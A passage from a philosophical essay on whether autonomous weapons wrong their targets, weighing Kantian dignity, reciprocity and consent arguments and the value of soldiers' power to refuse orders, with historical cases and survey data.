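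An agent-relative duty, which concerns the commander's own conduct, may seem to forbid her to use the machine. If the machine is her instrument, she herself kills the two people, while the soldiers would kill the other five. She would then resemble Marta, who may not kill the baker to prevent two murders.

The two cases are less alike than they look. Marta would kill the baker to save the prisoners, but the commander gains nothing from the two deaths and would be glad if the machine made no mistakes. The commander is also choosing between two ways of carrying out her own attack. The soldiers would be acting on her orders, so she cannot treat their five killings as no concern of hers. And if she cannot tell in advance who will die, sending the machine lowers each villager's risk from 0.5% to 0.2%, whereas the baker would have been in no danger if Marta had left him alone. An agent-relative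 view can therefore permit the machine, because the commander would be taking more care over her own conduct.

This holds only if the attack is permissible. Sparrow argues that a soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by saying that others kill three. Even if the villagers say they would prefer the machine, that does not settle the matter. He thinks their consent is close to coerced, since the army is offering them one danger under threat of a greater one. If the commander could leave the militia alone, or wait until the villagers had fled, she may have to reject both the machine and the soldiers.

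The strict non-delegation argument forbids using the machine in an otherwise justified attack if nobody judges the individual targets, even if the expected deaths fell from two to none. The commander would have to send the soldiers or call off an attack she had good reason to make. Filler thinks that a commander who accepts avoidable deaths to protect her conscience also has dirty hands. Eggert similarly says that it would be fetishistic to prefer more wrongful harm merely so that someone could answer for it. The critic can reply that no duty requires the commander to attack by impermissible means, but this assumes that using the machine is impermissible, which the argument was supposed to show. It seems more reasonable to require her to judge whether the machine can apply her description of the target well enough in that village, and to forbid its use if she cannot tell.

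Sending the machine may also change who dies, even if fewer people die in total. Suppose the commander learns that the software often mistakes crutches for rifles, and that two men in the village walk on crutches. Soldiers would recognise the crutches at once, so the two men would be safer if she sent the human unit. If she sent the machine, she would protect their neighbours by putting these two in much greater danger. They could fairly object that she knew this and sent it anyway, and she could not answer them by saying that the average risk had fallen.

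## What is owed to the person targeted

The two men on crutches could object to the machine because it put them in greater danger. Suppose instead that the machine kills someone who everyone agrees is a proper target and who would have died anyway. Anton, an enemy gunner, is carrying shells to a howitzer. An artillery officer might fire at the howitzer without ever seeing him. A pilot might watch him on a screen and launch a missile. Or the commander's loitering drone might classify him as a combatant and launch the same missile without anyone's approval. Anton would die at the same moment in each case and never learn what had killed him, but many critics think that being killed by the drone would wrong him in a way that being killed by the officer or the pilot would not. They usually say that it would violate his dignity.

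Kant contrasts dignity with price. Something has a price if something else could replace it, while a being with dignity has an inner worth that allows no equivalent (4:434–435). He thinks rational beings have this worth because of their autonomy (4:436). Koch points out in *Human Dignity and “Autonomous” Robotics* that dignity is not an empirical characteristic, because it belongs to people as what Kant calls noumenal beings, or things in themselves. It seems to follow that no weapon can damage Anton's dignity, though whoever kills him may fail to respect it.

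### How respect for persons can allow killing

If killing someone always meant treating him merely as a means, the humanity formula would forbid all three attacks, and nobody would need a special argument about machines. Kant accepted that states may defend themselves by force, but he did not use the humanity formula to explain why one soldier may kill another.

A Kantian could start from Kant's claim that force is rightful when it stops someone from wrongly limiting another person's freedom (6:231). The troops who fire at Anton to stop the shelling are not using him, since they would be better off if he had never come. If they shelled his home village to make him desert, they would be using the villagers. This explanation works less well if Anton's army is resisting an unjust invasion, because then he is not wrongly limiting anyone's freedom.

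Nagel's explanation in *War and Massacre* applies whichever side is in the right. He thinks that people must direct anything they intentionally do to someone at him as a subject, and that hostility must respond to whatever about him justifies it. Anton's enemies shoot at him because he is operating a gun. He could understand that reason, and would probably act on it in their place, though he does not want to die. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, appeal instead to a kind of agreement in which soldiers on both sides give up their right not to be attacked by each other.

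On each of these accounts, Anton keeps some claims against his enemies. They may not torture him, for example, or shoot him after he surrenders. In a passage that Ulgen cites, Kant says that people owe respect even to a criminal, and he condemns punishments that dishonour humanity, such as having a man torn apart by dogs (6:463). So a Kantian can accept that someone may be killed and still object to how it is done.

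The critics have to show that sending the drone is a wrong way to kill Anton. Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, warns that merely asserting a threat to dignity would beg the question. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* proposes a strict test, under which critics must find a property that all autonomous weapons have, that nothing else has, and that is always incompatible with dignity. Critics have struggled to agree on one. But the property has to be unique to autonomous weapons only if a critic wants to forbid the drone and still allow artillery.

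### Treating a person as an object

Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn argued in 2013 that using autonomous weapons means abandoning the concept of human dignity. Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, quotes them in *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Johnson and Axinn accepted that machines sometimes kill people by accident, but they thought that anyone who programs a robot to kill people is treating rational beings as mere objects. They also held that a machine can only mimic moral action. On this view, a drone that spared a surrendering soldier would not be showing mercy.

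It is unclear who treats Anton as an object. The drone's software processes him as a pattern in an image, but if it has no attitudes, it can no more disrespect him than a falling tree could. The complaint must then be about the commander. But the artillery officer also aims at a position on a map and gives no thought to the man standing there.

Pop makes this objection to dignity arguments in general. If Anton's dignity comes from his ability to make his own choices, any weapon that kills him against his will destroys that ability, and she finds no satisfactory explanation of why an autonomous weapon is worse. Sharkey (2018), who thinks autonomous weapons can offend against dignity, agrees that they are not unique in this. A mine buried beside the howitzer would recognise Anton even less than the drone does, since it would kill a child just as readily. Adding that machines only mimic morality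 does not answer the objection, because a rifle doesn't even do that. Mimicry is a problem only if the machine has taken over a task that requires real morality.

Pop also considers the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's idea of dignity as a high rank that nobles once had and every human being now shares. On this view, it might be an insult to be killed by something of lower rank. She objects that a virus would then violate the dignity of the person it kills, which seems absurd. She also suspects that the view amounts to speciesism, an unexplained preference for one's own species.

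Kant's example of the dogs suggests an answer to the first objection. The people who set the dogs on the condemned man dishonour him, but the dogs don't, and usually nobody sends a virus. A Kantian can also avoid speciesism by ranking beings according to whether duty can bind them, so that a Martian bound by duty would be Anton's equal. But a bullet ranks as low as a drone on this scale. To explain why the drone is an insult and the bullet is not, the critic has to say that the drone makes a decision about Anton that a person ought to have made.

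### A human decision as something owed

The philosopher Peter Asaro argues for that. According to Skerker and colleagues, he thinks that laws of this kind cannot be automated because they were written for people to interpret. His example is due process, which he describes as a right to question the rules and to appeal to informed human judgement. Even if a program identified targets better than any soldier, Asaro would use it only to advise the person making the decision.

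Ulgen (2020), in *Human Dignity in an Age of Autonomous Weapons*, finds two ideas of dignity in Kant. One is a status that brings rights and duties, and she argues that autonomous weapons deny the equality of persons and weaken the duty not to harm others. The other is respectful treatment, which she thinks an army fails to give when it replaces human combatants with machines. Kant's kingdom of ends, an ideal community whose members are all subject to the laws they make, helps explain her point about equality. A soldier who decides that Anton may be killed applies a rule that would also allow Anton to kill him, while the drone applies that rule without being subject to any rule itself.

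Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, wrote that a person must consider each use of force and "sign off" on it. Otherwise, he thought, the death is arbitrary and the victim has died like a pest. He added that people cannot appeal to a machine's humanity. In *Non-conscious on conscious violence* (2025), an essay shortlisted for the Berggruen Prize, Haiden replies that engineers could build a machine to stop attacking when people throw down their weapons. Surrendering to such a machine might even be safer, since human captors sometimes abuse or torture their prisoners.

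This answers only part of Heyns's complaint. A soldier who raises his hands is giving a signal that a machine could detect. But suppose Anton shouts that his officers are holding his brother hostage and that he will stop carrying shells if someone frees him. Anton wants someone to believe him and change the plan, and nobody has agreed on a signal for that.

Soldiers hardly ever get such a hearing from anybody, which is a difficulty for Asaro and Heyns. If the artillery officer shells the wood at night, Anton has no chance to plead, and the officer has approved only a grid reference. C. Anthony Pfaff, a retired American colonel, still finds the comparison with courts useful in *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, published in The Strategy Bridge. A human judge can ask whether she would have done the same in the defendant's place, and may find a reason for mercy that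 nobody had considered before the trial. A machine cannot do this, so its verdict would be impersonal even if it were correct. Pfaff accepts that a battlefield is no place to negotiate, but says what matters is that a person considers the reasons against an attack as well as those for it.

Pfaff thinks a machine that takes in more factors is still only processing reasons to harm. That seems wrong about Arkin's governor, which checks for prohibitions before letting the robot fire. But it can find only prohibitions that somebody listed in advance. A pilot watching Anton might notice that he was carrying a wounded man instead of a shell and hold fire without any rule about it. The artillery officer couldn't notice this either. So the argument supports having a human observe Anton, and it counts against distant artillery as well as the drone.

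### Whether soldiers are owed a dignified death

Paul Scharre, who writes on military technology, finds this complaint strange. Pfaff quotes his remark that no legal, ethical or historical tradition gives enemies "the right to die a dignified death in war". Soldiers have burned, drowned and bled to death for centuries without anyone concluding that their killers had violated such a right. Koch observes that imprecise weapons often left people to die slowly in degrading conditions, without effective medical care. He suggests that autonomous weapons might even be preferable on grounds of dignity if they killed instantly.

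Pfaff replies that Scharre has missed the point, because moral agents owe one another respect in Kant's sense whether or not death by robot is more horrible than other deaths. Suppose a company dismisses two women on the same day with the same pay. A manager read the first woman's file and decided to let her go, while a program chose the second and nobody looked at her file. The second woman has a complaint even if the manager would have made the same choice.

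The reply does show that two people can suffer the same outcome even if only one of them is wronged. But it doesn't show that Anton's enemies owe him what an employer owes an employee, and the artillery officer would not have read Anton's file either.

Pfaff ends up defending autonomous weapons. He borrows a principle from the philosopher Arthur Applbaum: if a policy sometimes benefits a person and never makes him worse off, those who follow it can be said to act for his sake. If machines were more precise than soldiers and never killed out of revenge or fatigue, an army that used them could show respect for people, even with no human relation between killer and victim. But this condition is hard to meet. The machine that mistook crutches for rifles lowered the average risk in the village, but it made two men worse off, so the commander could not say that she was acting for their sake.

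Deane-Peter Baker, a military ethicist, makes a more practical objection in The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons*. He expects armies to prefer aircraft that a pilot can fly remotely or switch to autonomous operation. If such an aircraft killed Anton, only the person at the switch would know which mode it was in, and everyone else could say only that Anton's dignity might have been violated. Baker grants that a wrong can be invisible, as when nobody ever catches a peeping Tom. But he thinks the laws of war are pragmatic rules that deal almost entirely with physical harm, and that an invisible violation is an odd basis for such a rule.

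Baker adds that the moral idea of human dignity is recent. It was uncommon in English before the twentieth century, and China's submissions to the UN's expert group on these weapons included nearly every common objection except the objection from dignity. But the word's age proves little. Baker quotes the historian of dignity Remy Debes, who notes that the old slave narratives do not use the term in its moral sense. The people who wrote them evidently still knew they had been wronged. Baker's point about invisible violations is better, but it shows that a treaty would be hard to enforce, not that Anton would have no complaint.

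Such doubts have made some opponents of the weapons cautious, and Sharkey advises opponents not to rely only on dignity. Perišić (2025) finds that people who oppose a complete ban do not necessarily think the weapons respect dignity, and may prefer another remedy.

### A relation between enemies

Building on Nagel, Sparrow argues in his 2016 article that people must maintain an "interpersonal" relationship with their enemies even while killing them. The attacker has to acknowledge what makes the other person a legitimate target and accept that this person might have had a right not to be attacked. Sparrow doesn't require the two to meet, or the target to receive a hearing or a gentle death. When a robot chooses the target, it can seem that nobody acknowledges the target in this way.

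Sparrow concedes that this argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the drone is only the commander's tool, the relationship is between her and Anton, even though she does not know who he is. Skerker and colleagues also think Sparrow misreads Nagel, who they believe was concerned mostly with the person being attacked. An attack respects Anton if it targets him for something he chose to do, such as becoming a soldier, and not for his ethnicity or for being in the wrong place. A sophisticated machine could make that distinction, and might do so better than artillery, which would also kill a medic standing next to him.

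Sparrow therefore relies on convention. Mutilating a dead soldier causes him no suffering, but it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. Societies differ about what counts as mutilation but agree that people owe the dead some respect. Sparrow thinks the same is true of ways of killing. Surveys find strong hostility to letting robots kill, so he concludes that sending a robot to kill someone expresses profound disrespect for that person, and that such weapons are evil in themselves.

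Skerker and colleagues find the surveys unconvincing. They also point out that other weapons people call evil in themselves, such as poison gas and napalm, cause gratuitous suffering, which an autonomous weapon need not do. Haiden doubts that sending a machine has any fixed meaning. He imagines a newspaper that sends a critic with no appreciation of music to review a piano concert. The pianist could reasonably feel insulted, but he might be pleased if the critic is widely read and likely to help his career. An army that sends a drone may be treating its enemies as vermin, or it may have chosen the drone because drones are less likely to hit their families.

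An insult can depend on convention and still be real. Someone who uses an offensive word, knowing what it means to his listener, can't excuse himself by saying that it is only a sound. Similarly, a commander has some reason not to kill people with robots, but only as long as most people see such a death as degrading. If soldiers came to think of drones as they now think of artillery, Anton would lose this complaint without anyone treating him differently. This reason also seems too weak to outweigh the lives of bystanders whom a more accurate weapon would spare.

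### What combatants give up

Skerker and colleagues want an objection that applies to the drone but not to artillery, and they look for it in what makes killing in war permissible in the first place. Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. Everyone normally has a right that others not kill him.
2. Soldiers on each side give up this right against enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war. Each may then attack the other without wronging him.
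3. A person can give such a permission only to a being that can have duties.
4. A machine cannot have duties.
5. A soldier who holds the permission cannot pass it on to something that could not have received it from the enemy.
6. Therefore an officer who sends a machine to select and kill enemy soldiers wrongs them.

They support the fifth step with everyday cases. A client who lets her accountant see her financial records has not allowed him to send them to another firm. An executive who has authority to negotiate a deal cannot hand that authority to his seven-year-old daughter. Likewise, they think an army would wrong its enemies by sending trained dogs or children to kill them.

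They write that soldiers give up the right to "other human agents alone", but they don't base this on species. The permission goes to beings who understand moral rules as moral, and so grasp the value of a human life. In their view, people grasp this value because they know they will die and have projects of their own that matter to them. A machine could log everything it did but could not fear death or enjoy being alive. They think even a sociopath is better placed than a machine to understand the value of a life, because he at least values his own.

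On this view, the drone differs from older weapons because it does the targeting itself. A missile officer on a submarine never sees the people he kills, but he chooses the target and can think about what he is doing. He also knows that he and his fellow citizens are open to attack.

Skerker and colleagues concede that this does not apply to unsophisticated weapons, which are simply tools. Oddly, this gives Anton a complaint against a sophisticated drone but not against a mine. He may not even have one against the commander's drone if it only matches shapes. For more advanced machines, they have to explain how something could follow the laws of war as well as a soldier without being a moral agent. They answer that soldiers break those laws for different reasons. One mistakes a camera for a gun, another reacts too late, and another sees everything clearly but weighs the lives at stake wrongly.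 A machine that rarely misidentified anything and never reacted late could have a better record than soldiers without understanding why killing matters.

The most obvious objection is that no soldier ever made such an agreement. Skerker and colleagues accept this and say only that soldiers "can be modeled as" giving up the right. They base this on a duty to support just institutions, including foreign ones, which requires people not to insist on rights that would stop another country's soldiers from protecting their own people. They limit the argument to volunteers and leave conscripts for another occasion. If Anton's government forced him into the army, it is much less clear what he has given up.

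Other philosophers deny that soldiers fighting an unjust war gain any permission to kill. Skerker and colleagues do not try to refute them, because they aim to explain why many people, especially soldiers, recoil from these weapons, which is a more modest goal than showing that the weapons are wrong. They admit in a footnote that one of the three does not find death by robot worse than death by terrorist.

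If the agreement is imaginary, someone also has to say what its terms are. In the argument, some of the terms come from what would benefit soldiers on both sides. The rule that force must be necessary, for instance, lets soldiers take an objective but spares them pointless violence. Soldiers who thought only about their own benefit might well accept machines, especially machines that recognised surrender more reliably than frightened men do. So benefit alone does not explain why the agreement covers only beings with duties. That limit must come from the idea that people give up such rights only to their moral equals. The idea may be correct, but the agreement does not prove it.

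### Parties who can give each other reasons

Brand (2023), in *Why reciprocity prohibits autonomous weapons systems in war*, thinks Asaro and Sparrow make the relationship too one-sided because they ask only how the attacker sees the target. He draws on Korsgaard, for whom reasons arise between people, to argue that a duty must bind both parties whichever role each has. A civilian can tell a soldier that her being a bystander is a reason not to shoot her. In return, she must accept that he could say the same to her if their roles were reversed.

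Brand argues that two parties can exchange roles in this way only if they are the same basic kind of being, a requirement he calls "constitutive symmetry". Machines will never meet it, however capable they become, because they are not concerned with mortality as people are. He therefore thinks the laws of war already imply a categorical ban, which does not depend on predicting what future machines will be able to do.

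But Anton and the commander can exchange roles. He could send a drone and she could carry shells, and each could give the other reasons. Brand's argument requires that the machine, not the commander, be the party that faces Anton, which brings back the question of who is doing the killing. Brand's condition is also too strong if it applies to everyone to whom soldiers owe a duty. A baby in a war zone can't offer reasons or imagine being a soldier, but soldiers still may not target her. If the condition applies only to those who owe duties, Brand's argument comes close to the simpler claim that duty cannot bind a machine.

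His reason for that claim is not Kant's either, because Kant's account does not make the authority of the moral law depend on a fear of death. An immortal being who could recognise a law and act on it would be a member of the kingdom of ends, though it might struggle to imagine Anton's situation.

Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves, two of Skerker's co-authors, have objected that a ban of this kind would also cover cruise missiles and long-range artillery, and that armies would then have to fight at close quarters, where far more people would die. Brand cites a Canadian-led UN study that attributes the lower death tolls of recent wars to smaller-scale fighting and better healthcare, not to long-range artillery. He also says that people can ban one weapon without first banning every other weapon that may be wrong. Both points are reasonable replies to the fear of bloodier wars, but they do not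 explain how the artillery officer stands in a better relation to Anton than the commander does.

Brand is also aware that a ban might lead to more deaths. His reply to someone who expects autonomous weapons to cut casualties by 10% is that most unlawful deaths result from military strategy, not from rogue soldiers, so armies could save many people by changing strategy. An army could presumably change its strategy and use the weapons too, and Brand says he remains sympathetic to those who want to do both.

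### If a machine could recognise persons

Campaigners for a ban have often argued that autonomous weapons cannot tell soldiers from civilians. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, advise them to put dignity first, because on the usual argument the weapons would become acceptable once they could tell the difference. A better classifier would not weaken any of the five dignity arguments. But most of them would be hard to defend if a machine could recognise Anton as a person, understanding that his life matters to him and that he can make claims on others.

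If a machine could have duties, Johnson and Axinn's argument would fail, since the machine would not be treating Anton as an object or merely mimicking morality. Sparrow's argument about the relationship between enemies would also fail, although sending the machine might still be an insult as long as people saw it as one. Skerker and colleagues would have to allow soldiers to give their permission to the machine, because their argument does not reserve that permission for human beings as such. Ulgen's point about equality would also lose its force if the same law bound the machine and Anton.

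Brand says that Asaro's case for a ban would fail too and that only Brand's own would hold. This may be unfair to Asaro, who thinks that justice depends on human judgement and that a machine would not be an acceptable substitute however well it performed. Asaro's argument could therefore still hold, but he would have to explain why a being that fully understood the law should not apply it just because it was not human, and he would find it hard to avoid Pop's suspicion of speciesism. Brand's argument holds only because he rules out in advance that a machine could ever care about its own end. If one did, it is hard to see what asymmetry would be left.

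Haiden thinks these arguments are really about consciousness. He imagines a machine that reasons in complex ways about how to protect human life, risks its own destruction to do so, and kills very rarely. It takes Anton's life into account more carefully than an exhausted soldier might, but it feels nothing. Haiden suspects that Heyns would still object to it. If so, Heyns would be objecting because the machine cannot appreciate, as a conscious being could, that Anton has his own point of view, not because it fails to think about him.

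That seems a fair description of what troubles many people. It also makes the required recognition very hard to verify, because a machine could describe Anton's point of view in detail without having a point of view itself. Haiden is not persuaded that a death without this appreciation always violates dignity. The artillery officer is conscious and could appreciate Anton's life, but he was thinking about the range to the wood instead.

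## The soldier as an instrument and the power to refuse

The artillery officer who thought only about the range was doing what armies train their gunners to do. If an army wants its soldiers to work like parts of a gun, a critic of autonomous weapons has to explain what the army would lose by replacing them with a machine. Kant complained about armies that use soldiers this way, but both critics and defenders of autonomous weapons can use his complaint.

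### Hired to kill or be killed

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant gives two reasons why states should gradually abolish their standing armies. The first is that a state that is always ready for war alarms its neighbours, who then arm themselves too, until peace costs so much that a short war looks cheaper. The second is that hiring men to kill or be killed seems to use them as "mere machines and tools in the hand of another (the state)", which is incompatible with the rights of humanity in their own person (8:345). He does not object to citizens who train voluntarily from time to time to defend their country, so he cannot think that all soldiering turns people into tools.

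The *Metaphysics of Morals* helps explain the difference. Kant imagines a ruler who reasons that a farmer may eat his potatoes and slaughter his chickens because there would be far fewer of them without the farmer. The ruler thinks his subjects also owe their numbers largely to his government, so perhaps he may take them to war as he would take them hunting. Kant replies that this argument may hold for chickens, but citizens share in making the law. They must therefore consent, through their representatives, to each particular war as well as to war in general (6:345–346).

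Kant forbids a state to use its subjects as spies, assassins or poisoners, even in a war of self-defence, and he suspects that snipers who lie in wait for individuals belong in the same category (6:347). One reason he gives is that such methods would make the subjects unfit to be citizens.

Kant was writing only about people, so applying these passages to autonomous weapons is a reconstruction. A defender of drones can say that nobody wrongs a machine by using it as a tool, and that if assassination corrupts the people who carry it out, a state should give the work to something that cannot be corrupted. But Kant also forbids hiring foreigners as assassins, although this would leave the state's own subjects uncorrupted. His further reason is that underhanded methods destroy the trust enemies need to make a lasting peace. A drone that hunted named individuals might destroy that trust just as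 much. Kant's strategic complaint applies to robots too, since a stockpile of armed drones would also alarm neighbouring states.

### What an officer may refuse

Kant did not think soldiers should decide for themselves which orders to follow. In his 1784 essay on enlightenment, he says it would be ruinous if an officer on duty argued about whether an order was sensible. The officer must obey, but nobody may fairly stop him from later publishing his criticisms for the public to judge (8:37). On the same page, Kant describes a person in such a post as "part of the machine", this time without complaint. He seems to accept this because the same person can also speak to the public as someone who thinks for himself.

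This rule covers orders that seem unwise, but Kant says in a note in his book on religion (6:99) that people ought not to obey orders to do something evil. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (5:30), he imagines a prince who threatens to execute a man unless he gives false evidence against someone honourable. The man may not know whether he would be brave enough to refuse, but Kant thinks he must admit that he could. Kant thus leaves the soldier a narrow power to refuse. He may not debate every order or join a rebellion, but he must refuse to do what is plainly wrong, even if refusing means his death.

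An army that replaced this soldier with a drone would lose both his refusal and his published criticism. The drone's records might help someone else write that criticism, if the army released them.

### Sending machines instead of people

Arandjelović argues in *A Case for ‘Killer Robots’* that such weapons might kill very few people. Much of the technology comes from published research, and spies can steal much of the rest, so a major power with a robot army can expect its rivals to have one too. None of them would then risk its own people, and he thinks a battle between two robot armies would achieve almost nothing. A state without robots would be insane to fight one that had them. If the stronger state took over the weaker one without a fight, that would be bad, but he says a war would have ended the same way and killed people first. He also expects that fear for their reputations would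 usually deter strong states from doing this.

Arandjelović dismisses Kant's ethics as the antithesis of morality because it leaves out compassion. Yet he too thinks that a professional soldier gives up the enormous choice of whether to go to war to institutions that have repeatedly chosen badly. A Kantian could borrow his conclusion and argue that states should use machines instead of people if using people as machines wrongs them.

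His prediction is doubtful, though. A battle between robot armies would decide which side still had a defence, and the winner could then threaten the loser's cities. Weaker sides also often fight much stronger ones, as the Americans found in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Kant would not have counted an unresisted conquest as peace. Later in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (8:367), he rejects the quiet that a despotism imposes on "the graveyard of freedom".

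The same essay contains another difficulty for Arandjelović. Kant expects republics to be slow to go to war because the citizens who must consent to it would also have to fight, pay for the war and repair the damage (8:350). Robots would spare them the fighting. The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), defends the weapons but considers this the most persuasive objection to them, though he adds that it also applies to most of the weapons invented in the past century.

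In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on the Blog of the APA, Erich Riesen wants to protect soldiers from guilt as well as death. He imagines a drone strike that would kill three civilians along with its targets, to be decided either by one commander or by a vote of eleven people. If both would make the same wrong decision, Riesen prefers the panel, because blame that would crush one person is easier to bear when eleven share it. He compares this to pain, where it is better for a hundred people to have a slight ache than for one to be in agony. He thinks autonomous weapons would similarly spread the blame for mistakes among manufacturers, officials and commanders.

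On Kant's account of conscience, blame doesn't divide like this, because each panel member who voted for the strike is still responsible for that vote. Sharing the guilt may make it easier to bear, but perhaps only because each of them can point to the others. Still, Riesen is right that armies place a heavy moral burden on very young people, and a state that could achieve the same just aim without placing that burden on them would have a good reason to do so.

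### The freedom not to shoot

In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) argues that the important difference between a soldier and an autonomous weapon is that the soldier can refuse an order. Once the weapon has picked a target, it will attack. People may not know in advance when, where or whom it will kill, but no one at the point of attack can change the decision.

George Orwell described a case of this kind from the Spanish Civil War. He had gone out to snipe at the enemy trenches when a half-dressed man ran along the parapet, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not fire. He admitted that he was a poor shot and was thinking about getting back to his trench, but he also said that he no longer saw a man holding up his trousers as a "Fascist", only as a fellow creature.

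Leveringhaus argues that Orwell's refusal to shoot was valuable even though the man was a legitimate target, because killing a soldier can be permissible without being desirable. Pity and mercy are good reasons to hold fire even when the other man has no right to demand it. Leveringhaus therefore does not need to claim that an autonomous weapon violates anybody's dignity, and he doubts that it does.

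A second objection is that modern soldiers seldom have Orwell's opportunity. In the 1999 Kosovo war, NATO pilots bombed from 15,000 feet and never saw the people below. Leveringhaus replies that even these pilots have to decide whether to release the bomb. He accepts that his argument implies some existing weapons are worse than people usually think, including supervised ones whose operators have almost no chance to intervene.

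The most serious objection is that machines might save lives. Since Leveringhaus does not say that anyone owes the enemy mercy, he has to allow a commander to give up the chance of mercy for a large enough reduction in deaths. He concludes only that the reduction must be large and that defenders of the weapons have to prove it. This limit seems sensible, because in the village where soldiers would wrongly kill five people and the machine would wrongly kill two, the chance that a soldier might spare a militiaman would hardly justify three more dead villagers.

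An engineer could program a drone not to shoot at half-dressed men, but somebody could delete that instruction as easily as the rule about cemeteries in Arkin's governor. A Kantian would probably care less about Orwell's mercy than about a soldier's ability to see that an order is wrong and refuse it, because the soldier owes that refusal to the people the order would kill.

### Respect for one's own humanity

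In *Just say "no!" to lethal autonomous robotic weapons* (2015), the computer scientist William Fleischman thinks soldiers also owe something to themselves. He gives some weight to the respect enemies owe each other, but more to the respect "one owes to one's own humanity". He says people who hand a machine the decision to kill turn themselves into mere machines.

Fleischman takes this mostly from Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who thought it obscene to substitute a computer for human understanding and respect. He also quotes the Confederate general Robert E. Lee's remark that it is good we find war so horrible, or else we would grow fond of it. Fleischman does not cite Kant, but the humanity formula covers humanity in one's own person, and at 6:236 Kant says people must not make themselves a mere means for others. A Kantian version of Fleischman's argument would be that someone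 who kills without judging whether it is permissible has let others use her as a tool.

This fits a hired soldier who never questions an order better than it fits the drone's commander, who planned the attack and chose the weapon. She may have judged badly or too little, but it is hard to see how she has become a machine. The argument applies more clearly to a clerk who confirms every target the software suggests without looking at it. Oddly, an army could keep the clerk from becoming a machine by removing him and letting the software act alone.

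Fleischman also wants engineers to refuse. He points to David Parnas, a computer scientist who withdrew in 1985 from the American project to build a defence against nuclear missiles. Refusals like this would matter more if armies relied on machines, because engineers would be among the few people left who could stop an attack by refusing. But an engineer usually has to decide whether to build a weapon years before an attack, without knowing where it will be used or whom it will kill, so she cannot choose to spare a particular person in front of her, as Orwell did.

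### How often people refuse

All this would matter little if soldiers hardly ever refused. Leveringhaus says that soldiers have often failed to engage the enemy. The best-known evidence comes from the American army historian S. L. A. Marshall, who claimed in 1947 that no more than a quarter of riflemen fired in a typical battle of the Second World War. Historians have since questioned whether he had the data to support his claim. Even if he was right, many of the men who didn't fire may have been too frightened to do so.

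A massacre in Israel in 1956 is better evidence. On the first day of the Suez war, a battalion of border police received orders to shoot anyone who broke a new curfew in a group of Arab villages. Many villagers were at work in the fields and had not heard about it. At Kafr Qasim, the police shot nearly fifty people as they returned. In the other villages, most officers with the same order let people go home. An Israeli court later ruled that an order to commit such a crime is so plainly illegal that soldiers must disobey it.

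If drones had enforced that curfew, every village might have suffered what Kafr Qasim did, because the same software would have applied the same order everywhere. Not all the officers followed their consciences, but those who did saved lives. Good software would have rejected the order in every village, including Kafr Qasim, but the state that gives the orders also chooses the software. A government that wanted a massacre could choose software that would obey, and would no longer have to find enough people willing to carry it out.

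Another case shows how easily a government may find men willing to kill. In July 1942, the commander of a German reserve police battalion told his men they had to shoot the Jews of the Polish town of Józefów, and offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. According to the historian Christopher Browning in *Ordinary Men* (1992), about a dozen out of nearly five hundred accepted. Some others found ways to drop out after the shooting began, but Browning estimates that at least four-fifths of those assigned to shoot carried on. They killed about 1,500 people, though they could have refused without disobeying an order.

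### Eichmann's appeal to Kant

Benjamin Halevy, one of the judges in the Kafr Qasim case, also sat at the 1961 trial of Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. Eichmann had told the police that he had lived his whole life by Kant's moral principles, especially his idea of duty. When another judge asked what he meant, Eichmann gave a fairly accurate version of the universal law formula. He said he had stopped living by it once he was put to work on the murder of the Jews, because he was no longer master of his own deeds.

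Hannah Arendt, who reported on the trial in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), found his claim outrageous. She wrote that Kant's ethics depends on a person's own judgement, which rules out blind obedience. For Kant, every person acts as a lawgiver. In her view, Eichmann kept Kant's demand that a person make the principle behind the law his own, but replaced practical reason with Hitler's will as the source of that law. In a 1964 radio interview, she said more bluntly that, according to Kant, nobody has the right to obey.

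That last remark goes too far, since Kant tells the officer to obey and forbids rebellion against even a bad government. His work does contain material for a philosophy of obedience. But his exception for evil commands clearly covers the orders Eichmann received, and so does the example of the prince. Eichmann said he was not master of his deeds, which would be true of a drone but was an excuse in his case, because he could have refused the work.

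Arendt saw Eichmann as a man who did not think about what he was doing. The philosopher Bettina Stangneth has argued, partly from recordings of his conversations in Argentina, that he was a committed Nazi who played the obedient official in court. Neither account gives much reason to rely on conscience to prevent atrocities. Kant can say that Eichmann had a conscience and ignored it, but that conscience did not protect the people he deported.

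### What American troops in Iraq reported

Eichmann and the men at Józefów served a murderous state, so their conduct may show little about soldiers in an army that trains them to follow the laws of war. In autumn 2006, a US Army mental health team gave anonymous questionnaires to 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq. It was the first such survey to include questions about the treatment of non-combatants.

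| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| All non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| All non-combatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Torture should be allowed if it would save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| I would report a member of my unit for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 55% | 40% |
| I have hit or kicked a non-combatant when it was not necessary | 4% | 7% |

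Troops who had seen a lot of combat or were very angry were about twice as likely to report mistreating non-combatants. More than a quarter of the troops had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond.

Arkin has used these figures to argue that robots could behave better than soldiers. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* similarly calls the number of war crimes that American troops have admitted or seen "staggering", and points out that a robot feels no anger over a friend's death. A robot also doesn't fear for its own survival, so when in doubt it can hold fire where a soldier might reasonably shoot to protect himself.

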